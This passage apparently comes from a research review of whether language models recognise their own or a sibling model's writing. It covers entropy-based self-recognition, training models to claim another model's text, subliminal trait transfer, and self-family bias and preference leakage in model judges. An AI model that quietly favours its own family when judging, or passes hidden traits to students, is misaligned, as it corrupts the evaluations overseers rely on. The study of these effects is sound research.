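The effect also depended on model size. Among models of about 2 billion parameters, entropy was no lower on a model's own text than on other models' text. At about 70 billion, it was lower by 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. These results concern models reading their own text, which is a different case from a small judge reading its larger sibling's answers. A model of about 2 billion parameters may still be able to pick up a teacher's style, since the student that showed a preference for its teacher after 32 examples had only 1.5 billion.

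To test explicit recognition, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer. They could change this report by altering the model's stored representation of the question. In one case, they asked the model to think of a food, and it chose one. They then replaced its stored representation of that question with that of a request to describe haggis. The model reported that someone else had supplied its opening words, although it had written them itself.

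Next, they split this intervention in two. The part along the internal directions linked to surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. So in this test, the model's report did not depend on the signal that drives its implicit recognition. Attribution might work differently, since noticing an inserted opening is a narrower task than naming an author. But the result is a reason not to treat low entropy on a text as a sign that the model could identify its source.

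In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Tran (2026) surveyed 25 open models and found that 13 had an internal marker of their own messages. Six of those 13 did not recognise their own messages, and no model without the marker recognised its own.

### Teaching a model to give the answer

Models quickly get better at identifying authorship when they are trained on the correct answers. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to pick their own news summary from a pair in which the other was written by a human or another model. Before training, Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. After 500 training examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time.

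In distillation, a student model learns to produce another model's text without a label identifying the source. Here, the question included the texts, and the model learned only which option to choose.

The same method can teach a model to claim someone else's text. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen3 30B's answers as its own, and trained Qwen3 30B to do the same with GPT-OSS 120B's answers. This carried over to other kinds of question and other ways of presenting the texts. When the models later acted as judges, both also gave higher rankings to the text they had been trained to claim. Neither model was trained to claim a larger sibling's answers, but the method would allow it.

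Laubrock's study shows that such training can fail to carry over to other kinds of text. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made it rank human and AI chat messages the wrong way round. The training hardly changed how well classifiers could use the model's internal activity to tell human and AI texts apart, so it mainly affected how the model used information it already had.

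A model can also score well on a labelled test by judging quality instead of recognising style. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to attribute to themselves the text they rate as better. When the models compared two answers, their choices about authorship closely followed their choices about quality. Their accuracy was highest against weaker models and fell below chance against stronger ones. A small judge that uses this shortcut would often identify its larger sibling's answer by picking the better of two, without recognising the larger model's style.

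### When the student takes its teacher's name

Some experiments vary whose text a model trains on, but they measure the name the model gives itself. In July 2026, researchers fine-tuned open models on answers to 1,000 everyday prompts. They took the answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 and removed any that mentioned AI models or companies. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on human answers to the same prompts. They then asked each model 22 questions, such as who had made it, eight times each.

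The base version of OLMo 3 32B called itself GPT in 26% of its replies before any fine-tuning and in 46% after training on the human answers, which served as the control. The figure was 71% after training on GPT-4o's answers, so only about 25 points of the increase came from using GPT-4o's text instead of human text. Claude's text had a clearer effect. OLMo called itself Claude in 3% of replies after training on human answers, 53% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 54% after training on Claude Sonnet 5's. Answers from Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

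The names must have come from OLMo's earlier training, since the fine-tuning data contained none. ChatGPT appears 62.8 million times in OLMo 3's pre-training text, and DeepSeek appears 65,831 times. Dolma 1.7, an earlier collection of pre-training text, includes a conversation in which one speaker is labelled Claude. The researchers propose that the model had already linked certain ways of writing with certain names, and that fine-tuning on a style led it to give the linked name. This would also explain why fine-tuned models tended to name older, better-known members of the teacher's family instead of the teacher itself.

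To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" language, with broken grammar and no formatting. In two of three models, this removed nearly all the effect. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, a 66-point rise in claims to be Claude shrank to 28 points, so something besides surface style probably contributed. But the rewrite changed more than style, because the students were now training on an OpenAI model's wording.

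A follow-up in August 2026 tried to separate an answer's style from the model that produced it. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,000 prompts while imitating one another. The instructions named the model to imitate in half of the conditions and gave three unlabelled examples of its answers in the other half. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on these answers, making 36 combinations of student, writer, imitated model and method.

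The students' writing moved about 11 percentage points towards the imitated model's style, as measured by a classifier that could tell the three original styles apart with 82% accuracy. But the students claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often, which is indistinguishable from no change. Their rate of claiming to be the model that had written the answers was still 18 points higher than that of students trained on human text. For example, a student that learned from Gemini imitating Claude would write somewhat more like Claude without becoming more likely to call itself Claude.

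The result shows that style can change measurably without changing the name a student claims, but the imitations were only partial. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the classifier still found more of the actual writer's style in the student's text than of any other. The students may have kept the writer's name because they kept most of its style. However, the unlabelled examples produced much closer imitations than the named instructions did, and the students still did not claim to be the imitated model more often.

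Neither experiment tested whether the students could identify who wrote a text. A model trained on Claude's answers might learn to call itself Claude without learning to recognise those answers, or the reverse. It can also adopt Claude's name without adopting its views. After training on Claude's answers, one Qwen model called itself Claude in 40% of replies. When asked about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five replies, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 described the question as contested.

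### Can models name the source of a text?

Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about how well models attribute text. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed nine models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families one answer at a time and asked which family it came from. The answers covered mathematics, code, summaries, dialogue, politics and moral questions. Models did best on text from their own family, and many recognised more than 90% of it.

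The study also compared models released before the judge's training data ended with models released later. Judges identified the family correctly 34% of the time for the earlier models and 15% for the later ones. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to the judges probably having seen output from the earlier models in training. This is the most direct published support for the idea that exposure helps a prompted model name a text's source.

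This evidence is only correlational. Nobody changed what the judges trained on, and a model's text may be missing from the training data even if the model was released before the cutoff. Judges may also guess the families they have read most about. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time, so the judges' 15% accuracy on newer models suggests that they leaned towards the wrong families. The same tendency would produce correct answers for older models even if the judges recognised no style.

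Guessing could also explain part of the success within families. On mathematics, GPT models identified GPT text with an F1 score of 0.37. F1 combines the share of GPT texts that a judge catches with the share of its "GPT" answers that are correct. If the nine models supplied equal numbers of texts, two-ninths would come from GPT models, and a GPT judge that answered "GPT" every time would recognise 100% of its own family's text and score 0.36.

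Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of default directly in *Know Thyself?*. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 short and 100 longer texts. Every model then read all the texts and chose each one's author from a list of the ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and chance is 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts.

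The models' reasoning often linked polished writing with leading companies, which resembles the quality shortcut that St. Amand and colleagues found. Bai and colleagues also consider whether models favour GPT and Claude because they trained on those models' output, but say it is unclear why this should make a model attribute other text to GPT and Claude. Training on GPT's text should help a judge tell it apart from Kimi's or Grok's, and a judge that gives the same answer for all three has not shown that it can do this, whatever it trained on.

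The two studies' tasks differed in difficulty, because choosing among five families is easier than choosing among ten individual models, several of them from the same developer. Their results are compatible if the judges tended strongly to guess famous names but could also recognise style to some extent. Desai and colleagues' better results with the newest models do not show how much of this recognition comes from exposure, because that study did not vary the models' training data either.

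### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained one copy of a small model on its larger sibling's output, kept that output out of another copy's training, and asked both to attribute or judge the sibling's texts. The nearest comparison is between Llama 3.2 3B and versions of it fine-tuned as students of Llama 3.3 70B. Rawat and colleagues measured the probabilities these models gave to the larger model's answers, but did not ask them who had written the answers or which were better.

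Even in that comparison, the 3B model had some exposure before fine-tuning, because Meta had used token probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B to pre-train it. Fine-tuning gave the 3B model a measurable preference for its sibling's mathematical answers over those of three other models. It is unknown whether it would also have made the model better at naming its sibling. Llama 3 8B failed to use predictability when judging its own text, which suggests that fine-tuning might not have helped, at least without labelled examples.

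## Could the small model recognise the style without that training?

A small judge might recognise its larger sibling's answers without having trained on any of them. The reason could be visible cues, training data that the two models share, a style common to chatbots in general, or weights that the small model inherited from the larger one. There is evidence on each of these possibilities, but little of it comes from a small judge reading its larger sibling's answers.

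### What outsiders can see

A classifier with no connection to a model family can learn to spot that family's text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* describes a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, trained on 10,000 labelled responses from each of five chatbots. It identified the source of 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal was in word choice. A classifier given only the words, in random order, still reached 88.9%, and one given only formatting, such as headings and lists, reached 73.1%. Accuracy was 91.4% when another language model had paraphrased every response.

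When the task dictates the content of a text, a judge has less style to recognise, whatever it trained on. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on answers from eight model families, and it identified the right family 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. On a set of prompts unlike those in its training data, its accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice, but only 35.9% for rewriting a supplied passage and 39.4% for combining supplied notes.

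Desai and colleagues tested models under conditions closer to those of a prompted judge. They gave five large models one text at a time, with no labelled examples or list of candidates, and asked which model had written it. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Judge | Lab, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Lab, for texts from the other eight labs | Lab, all texts | Family | Exact model |
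|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The first three judges each come from one of the three best-recognised labs, but to score near 98% across all three, a judge must also recognise competitors' text.

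Exposure through the web may have helped Opus 5.5 recognise other models' writing. It named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026. Web exposure would produce this pattern, since older models' output has had longer to accumulate online. Opus also named the right lab for two models released after it. It cannot have learned their style from their own public output, but it had probably read text written by their predecessors.

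The bottom two rows are more relevant to small judges. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the same texts and mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic". A judge with a few billion parameters would probably do no better, so a 4B judge may be unable to use a cue that Fable 5.2 can. If such a judge recognised its larger sibling almost perfectly but no other model, visible cues alone would be a poor explanation.

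Style also passes between developers. The three strongest judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both models' developers of distilling Claude, and distillation would explain the mistake. If that is the cause, a small Claude judge that prefers its sibling's style might also favour Kimi's answers.

### How closely siblings resemble each other

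*FAID* (Ta, Cao Van and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-text detector that treats each model family as a single author, on the grounds that a company's models share architecture, data and training methods and so write alike. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check this. They adapted Qwen2.5-7B separately to each of five other families, using text from the oldest version they had of each. They then attributed new texts by comparing how well each adapted copy predicted them. Accuracy was 99.7% for new text from those versions and 84.3% for text from three later versions of each family.

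Most of a family's style therefore stayed the same across updates. Each adapted copy recognised newer models because it had trained on an older one, so a small judge trained on an earlier model's answers could also recognise its current larger sibling.

Different sizes of the same model are also hard to tell apart. The classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* separated all but one pair of models from different families with more than 90% accuracy. For pairs of Qwen2.5 models between 7B and 72B, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Modarres and colleagues got 61.4% for Llama 3.1 8B against 70B, and 82.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4. So when Llama 3.1 8B judges the 70B model's answers, it is often reading text it could have written itself.

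This resemblance may come partly from distillation. In the same study, the classifier distinguished Qwen3-8B from Qwen3-14B with 62.3% accuracy and from Qwen3-32B with 73.8%. The 8B and 14B models, both distilled from larger Qwen3 models, resembled each other more than either resembled the 32B, which may have been their teacher.

Training on the same data can be enough to make two models write alike. In an experiment for *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, although the models came from different developers and neither had trained on the other's text. The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.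 In both experiments, the models' style depended more on the fine-tuning data than on the starting model.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, used how predictable a text was to a model, rather than a trained classifier, to judge who wrote it. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 32B each wrote 300-token continuations of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. For each model in turn, a statistical test used its token probabilities to decide whether that model or one of the other three had written a text.

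With Llama 3 as the evaluator, the test missed 14% of Llama 3's own news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts. With any other model as the evaluator, it missed at most 4% of that model's own texts, and with Llama 2 it missed none. Radvand and colleagues attribute Llama 3's higher error rates to its similarity to Llama 2, though these rates do not show which model the missed texts were assigned to.

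The opposite error, attributing another model's text to the evaluator, never exceeded 2%. If the other three models supplied equal numbers of texts, at most 6% of a sibling's texts could have been mistaken for the evaluator's own. Most same-family errors were therefore failures to recognise the evaluator's own text, which would not lead a judge to favour its sibling.

The paper also gives a limit on how well any test can separate two similar sources. If models A and B draw each token independently from fixed probabilities P_A and P_B, the two error rates of any test on a text of N tokens satisfy

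α + β ≥ ½ exp(−N × KL(P_B ‖ P_A)).

For a 300-token answer, if two siblings diverge by 0.005 nats per token, the two error rates must add up to at least 11%. If a model and its rival diverge by 0.05 nats per token, that lower bound falls below one in a million. This is only a guide, because real models do not draw tokens independently. But it shows how a judge could find its sibling's answers hard to tell from its own and easy to tell from a rival's, even if neither sibling had trained on the other's text.

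### How much of the familiarity is general chatbot style?

Post-training pushes most chatbots towards similar phrasing, so a small judge might find its larger sibling's answers familiar only because they read like a chatbot's. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how much of the familiarity within a model family is specific to that family. They used two open 7B families whose developers released the model at each stage of training. OLMo-2 has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, in which the model imitates example answers), a version after direct preference optimisation (DPO, in which it learns from ranked pairs of answers) and a final version. Zephyr has a base model (Mistral 7B), an SFT version and a DPO version.

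Each of these seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers gave every story a *surprise score*, which is the average negative log-probability per token under a given model, or familiarity with the sign reversed. They placed the writing prompt before each story when scoring it, since short texts otherwise score high just because they are short. Without the prompt, a story consisting of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token.

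They then subtracted each story's surprise score under a family's base model from its score under the final model. A negative result means that training made the story more familiar. For OLMo-2, the average was +0.434 for stories by the base model, −0.121 for those by the SFT version, −0.567 for those by the DPO version and −0.581 for those by the final version, a range of 1.015 nats. Zephyr's averages fell in the same order, from +0.243 to −0.325, a range of 0.569 nats.

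Part of this is general chatbot style, because the other family's trained model reacted to the same stories in a similar way. The correlation between the two families was 0.68 on OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's. To remove the common part, the researchers calculated

F_own(y) − F_other(y),

where F is a family's trained score minus its base score for story y. What remained had a range of 0.692 nats for OLMo-2 and 0.261 for Zephyr. So about 68% of the change was specific to the family in OLMo-2, and about 46% in Zephyr. In both families, roughly 0.3 nats of the change was common to the two.

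The first and last stages inflate these shares because their stories are scored partly by the model that wrote them, and models predict their own text well. OLMo-2's two middle stages don't have this problem, and their family-specific scores still fell, from −0.264 to −0.542.

The family-specific part of this familiarity could have several causes, because a final OLMo-2 model shares its starting weights, its training examples and most of its training steps with the version that wrote the DPO stories. A small judge shares less with a larger sibling that the developer trained separately, so its family-specific familiarity is probably weaker.

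Familiarity affects a verdict only if the judge favours familiar text, and the study tested this as well. Every version judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers read the probability that it gave to each story, averaged over both display orders, and fitted

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length).

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story. When judges were asked which story was better, b went from −0.057 in OLMo-2's base model to −0.069 in its final version, a change of about half a percentage point on an average pair. In Zephyr, b went from +0.024 to +0.076, a move away from predictable stories. No trained judge's preference for the predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, but the data don't rule out growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

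If candour judgments worked the same way, a preference for predictable text learned in post-training could explain only a little of the 80% in the candour example. But no judge was given stories from its own family, so the study did not test whether judges favour their own family's style. It covered one model size and ten prompts, and some stories were cut off at the 220-token limit. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so an apparent preference for less predictable writing could equally be a preference for writing from later stages.

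Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix that last problem by having Zephyr write stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking Zephyr for improbable stories did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the randomness of sampling did, and so did selecting the least predictable ordinary stories, but both methods produced some self-contradictory stories. In a blind reading of eight pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six, so a judge that favours familiar text may sometimes be favouring the better text. They did not test judges on these pairs.

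The wording of the question changed the verdicts far more than predictability did. When asked which text was more creative, both base models nearly always chose a story over a scrambled copy of it, but all five trained versions failed this check. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All seven models passed when asked which text was better.

### Shared weights

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers develops the same preference. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this worked as long as both models came from the same base model. Later work traced most of the effect to the few positions where teachers with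 different traits would have chosen different tokens.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises a theory by Cloud and colleagues about two models with identical initial weights. Under suitable conditions, training one model on the other's output moves its weights in the direction the other's weights have already moved, whatever the output is about. The theory doesn't guarantee this when the initial weights differ.

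Several experiments fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, compared with 8.4% for Qwen without that training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students were trained on answers to ordinary instructions from a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had learned to count letters. A student built on the same Qwen model improved by 32.5 percentage points at letter counting. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, which was trained on answers from a teacher without the skill.

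Scores alone can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B, write invented words or numbers, and rewarded them using scores from a judge that favoured a particular animal. The judge was a copy of the student's own model. The student's preferences moved towards that animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, though the shifts were small. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other student's model family. Preference labels from a larger model contain no text to imitate, but this result suggests they could still pass on more than the developer intended, mainly between models that share weights.

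Whether transfer requires shared weights is now disputed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the initial weights, training data, size and architecture of base models, and found that a trait could pass between models that shared none of these. The negative results between model families therefore do not rule out transfer between separately trained models.

All of these experiments trained the student on the teacher's output or scores, and they measured traits such as a liking for owls, not whether the student recognised the teacher's writing. They do not show that shared weights produce recognition without exposure, though they suggest that the same amount of exposure may change a judge more if it shares weights with its sibling.

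Most siblings of different sizes do not share weights, because the developer trains each size separately. The exception is *pruning*, in which the developer removes parts of a large model and trains what is left. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes two small models, Sheared-Llama 1.3B and 2.7B, which their developers cut from Llama 2 7B and then trained further. Two measures of internal similarity could still link both to the original. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scores such links from 0 to 1. Pruned copies of GPT-2 averaged 0.937, while distilled students scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. A distilled student can therefore learn its teacher's style without its weights showing a link to the teacher.

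Pruned models can also lose the original's style. NVIDIA made its Minitron models by pruning larger models and then distilling the originals into the pruned versions. Modarres and colleagues' classifier separated Llama 3.1 8B from its 4B Minitron descendant with 74.6% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and the separately trained 70B. It separated Mistral NeMo 12B from its 8B Minitron descendant with 99.6% accuracy. Later training had evidently changed how that model wrote, so a small judge may not find the larger model's answers familiar even if it inherited that model's weights.

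### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about which judges will favour the larger model's answers more than their quality warrants. In the table, all judges are equally capable and only one explanation applies at a time.

| Explanation | Unexposed judge, other family | Unexposed judge, same family | Exposed judge, other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | No | No | Yes |
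| Visible cues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared training data and recipe | No | Yes | No |
| General chatbot style | Only against less typical answers | Only against less typical answers | Only against less typical answers |
| Shared weights | No | Only if one model descends from the other | No |

General chatbot style does not easily explain the 80% in the candour example, because the rival is also a chatbot. A judge relying on that style would prefer either chatbot to a human writer, but would prefer its sibling to the rival only if the sibling's answers were more typical of chatbots. Visible cues would sway judges from every family that were capable enough to detect them, including judges that had never been trained on the large model's text.

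Shared training and shared weights both predict that an unexposed sibling will favour the large model. If shared training is the cause, a small model that the developer trained separately on the same data should show the preference, but a model pruned from the large one and then given very different post-training should not. If shared weights are the cause, only the pruned model should show it.

Only the exposure explanation predicts that the judge's preference will grow as it trains on more of the large model's text, with everything else about the judge held constant. It also predicts that training the same small model on the rival's answers would shift its verdicts towards the rival. Suppose a copy of the small judge without the exposure picked the large model in 65% of pairs instead of 80%. Exposure would then account for 15 percentage points, and the other 15 points above an even split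 could come from real candour or any of the other explanations.

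## How much does a shared family change a judge's verdicts?

In a comparison of four open model families, judges supported their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more than judges from the other families supported the same answers. Experiments in which the judged model had trained on the judge's text found larger shifts. Other studies found no shift, or found that judges were harsher on their own family. All of these studies measure the combined effect of everything that links two models, and exposure may be only part of it.

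### Comparing judges on the same answers

Awuni and colleagues tried to separate family preference from the quality of the answers. They used a large and a small model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared answers to 194 prompts from all six pairs of families, but never judged its own output. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both display orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

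If a judge chose the same answer in both orders, that answer's family received one point. If the winner changed with the order, each family received half a point. A family's *support* from a judge is its average over all prompts and opponents. Every comparison shares out one point, so the support that a judge gives to the four families always averages 50%. The support that judge j gives to family c is then

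P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the family's strength across all judges and γ_jc is any extra support, positive or negative, from this particular judge. By construction, the γ terms add up to zero for each judge and for each family.

The obvious test of bias stays within one judge's row of results. It takes the support that the judge from family f gives to its own family and subtracts the average support it gives to the other three. Since the four figures add up to 2, the difference is

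P(f, f) − ⅓ [2 − P(f, f)] = 4/3 (b_f + γ_ff).

The result still includes the family's strength, b_f. A judge from a strong family will therefore look biased even if γ_ff is zero, and a judge from a weak family may look fair even when it is biased.

Awuni and colleagues instead keep the family fixed and compare judges. They take the support that family f receives from its own judge and subtract the average it receives from the other three judges:

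P(f, f) − ⅓ Σ P(j, f) = 4/3 γ_ff,

where the sum runs over the other three judges. Every term contains b_f, so it cancels. What remains is the extra support from the family's own judge. The table gives both measures for each family, in percentage points.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference within the judge's row | Difference between judges |
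|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The comparison between judges gives Qwen's and Yi's the same lift, although within the rows Qwen's looks heavily biased and Yi's looks fair. The row measure correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength, so it mostly measured quality. The four lifts average 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

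A shift of that size can matter when models are close. It was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on a snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, where the median gap was 1.09 points. This comparison is rough because the two scales differ. The shift would matter less in the candour example. With other differences held constant, sharing a family multiplied the odds of a judge's support by about 1.35. Dividing the odds behind the small judge's 80% by 1.35 gives about 75%, so a family preference of this size would leave most of the large model's lead unexplained.

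These figures come from the larger judges. With judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the lift was 4.6 points. In a second run with small judges, which used higher numerical precision and a different set of prompts, it was 6.6 points. Small judges therefore seem to favour their own family about as much as large ones do. However, Awuni and colleagues do not specify which size of each model wrote the answers, so we don't know whether either run had small models judging larger siblings.

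### What might explain the 6.7 points

Awuni and colleagues checked whether differences in answer quality could explain the judges' preference for their own family. Three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The team excluded one researcher for poor-quality annotations, under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. On the 248 of these that could be matched to verdicts from all four judges, the regression coefficient for sharing a family was 0.370 before adjusting for the human verdicts and 0.382 afterwards. The coefficient would have fallen if quality, as the humans judged it, explained the preference. However, the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, which limits the check.

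Familiarity averaged −0.69 per token for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, so a typical token was about twice as probable in the judge's own family's answers. When Awuni and colleagues added the difference in familiarity between the two answers to their regression, the family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

That does not mean familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this type of regression, adding a variable can change the coefficients of other variables even if it is unrelated to them. A shared training recipe might also make an answer both more predictable to a judge and better by that judge's standards, without predictability affecting the verdict. To settle this, researchers would need answers that differ in predictability but not quality, which Nik Khah and Bahreini struggled to produce.

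Another possible explanation is that some judges are better at recognising quality than others. Suppose no judge favours its own family, and support follows

P(j, c) = 0.5 + k_j b_c,

where k_j is how strongly judge j responds to quality. A family's apparent lift is then (k_f − k̄) b_f, where k̄ is the average for the other three judges. It is positive if a strong family has a discerning judge, or if a weak family has a poor one.

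Some of the results fit this pattern. Yi was the weakest family, and its judge gave it 49.7% support, almost exactly chance. Qwen was the strongest, and its judge was the most consistent, but even so it changed its choice in 42.1% of pairs when the display order changed. Removing Qwen's judge cut the overall lift to 3.7 points, whereas removing any other judge left it between 7.1 and 9.1.

Differences in judging skill explain Gemma's results less well. Its judge changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs. A judge with a stable preference and random mistakes would change its choice at most half the time, because 2p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.5, so Gemma's judge must often have followed the order. Following the order should have kept its support for each family near 50%, yet it gave its own below-average family 54.3%. Differences in skill may therefore explain part of the lift, but probably not all of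 it. The adjustment for human verdicts would not remove the part due to skill, because it assumed that every judge responded equally to quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression that does allow judges to differ in this way. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers, and trained annotators scored the same answers. In simplified form, the regression is

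judge's score = δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j (if the answer is its own) + λ_F (if a relative wrote it),

where δ_j allows for a lenient or strict judge and β_j for how closely its scores track the human ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of other models in their families.

This regression has the opposite weakness. It has no term for the strength of the model that wrote each answer, so only the human scores account for quality. Any quality that the annotators missed in GPT-4o's answers could count as GPT-4o's bias towards itself. Agreement between the annotators was low on a standard measure (0.28, where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Both studies find a family effect despite their different weaknesses, which makes the effect more credible than either study alone would.

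### When the judged model learned from the judge

Preference leakage produces larger effects, but the training runs in the opposite direction, with the judged models learning from the judges. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. These students had no prior chat training, which reduced the chance that they had already learned from other chatbots. The students then answered questions from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks, and the three original models judged their answers in pairs.

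The *preference leakage score* compares how two judges treat the same two students. If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, the score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) },

where AVG(i, j) is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's student contributes 10/50, or 20%. Gemini's student contributes the same, and the score is 20%.

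Like Awuni and colleagues' measure, the score holds the answers fixed and changes the judge, but it isn't measured in percentage points. If the two judges gave GPT-4o's student win rates of 90% and 70%, the gap would still be 20 points, but the score would be 31%. The gap also combines two biases, since GPT-4o may favour its student and Gemini may favour its own. If the two biases were equal in the first example, each would have moved the win rate by only 10 points.

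Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%. All the large scores involve Gemini, so preference leakage does not always occur when the judge wrote the student's training data. GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar answers, in which case each would rate the other's student about as highly as its own, and the score would not reflect any bias they share.

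Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the *generator*, the model that wrote the student's training data. To limit costs, they did this only with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students.

| Judge's relationship to the generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
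| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the "inheritance" experiments. Li and colleagues trained a new Mistral model on answers written by the Mistral model that had learned from a judge. The judge's style passed through the first Mistral model to the second, which the judge then assessed. The paper's definition of inheritance also covers a judge trained on the generator's output, but Li and colleagues did not test this. That case is closer to an exposed small judge, which has learned from the model it assesses.

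The last two rows replace the original judges with other models from the same families. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a score of 8.9%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave 2.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to greater differences in architecture and training data. But the older models are also weaker judges, and a judge that chooses nearly at random has little effect on either student's win rate.

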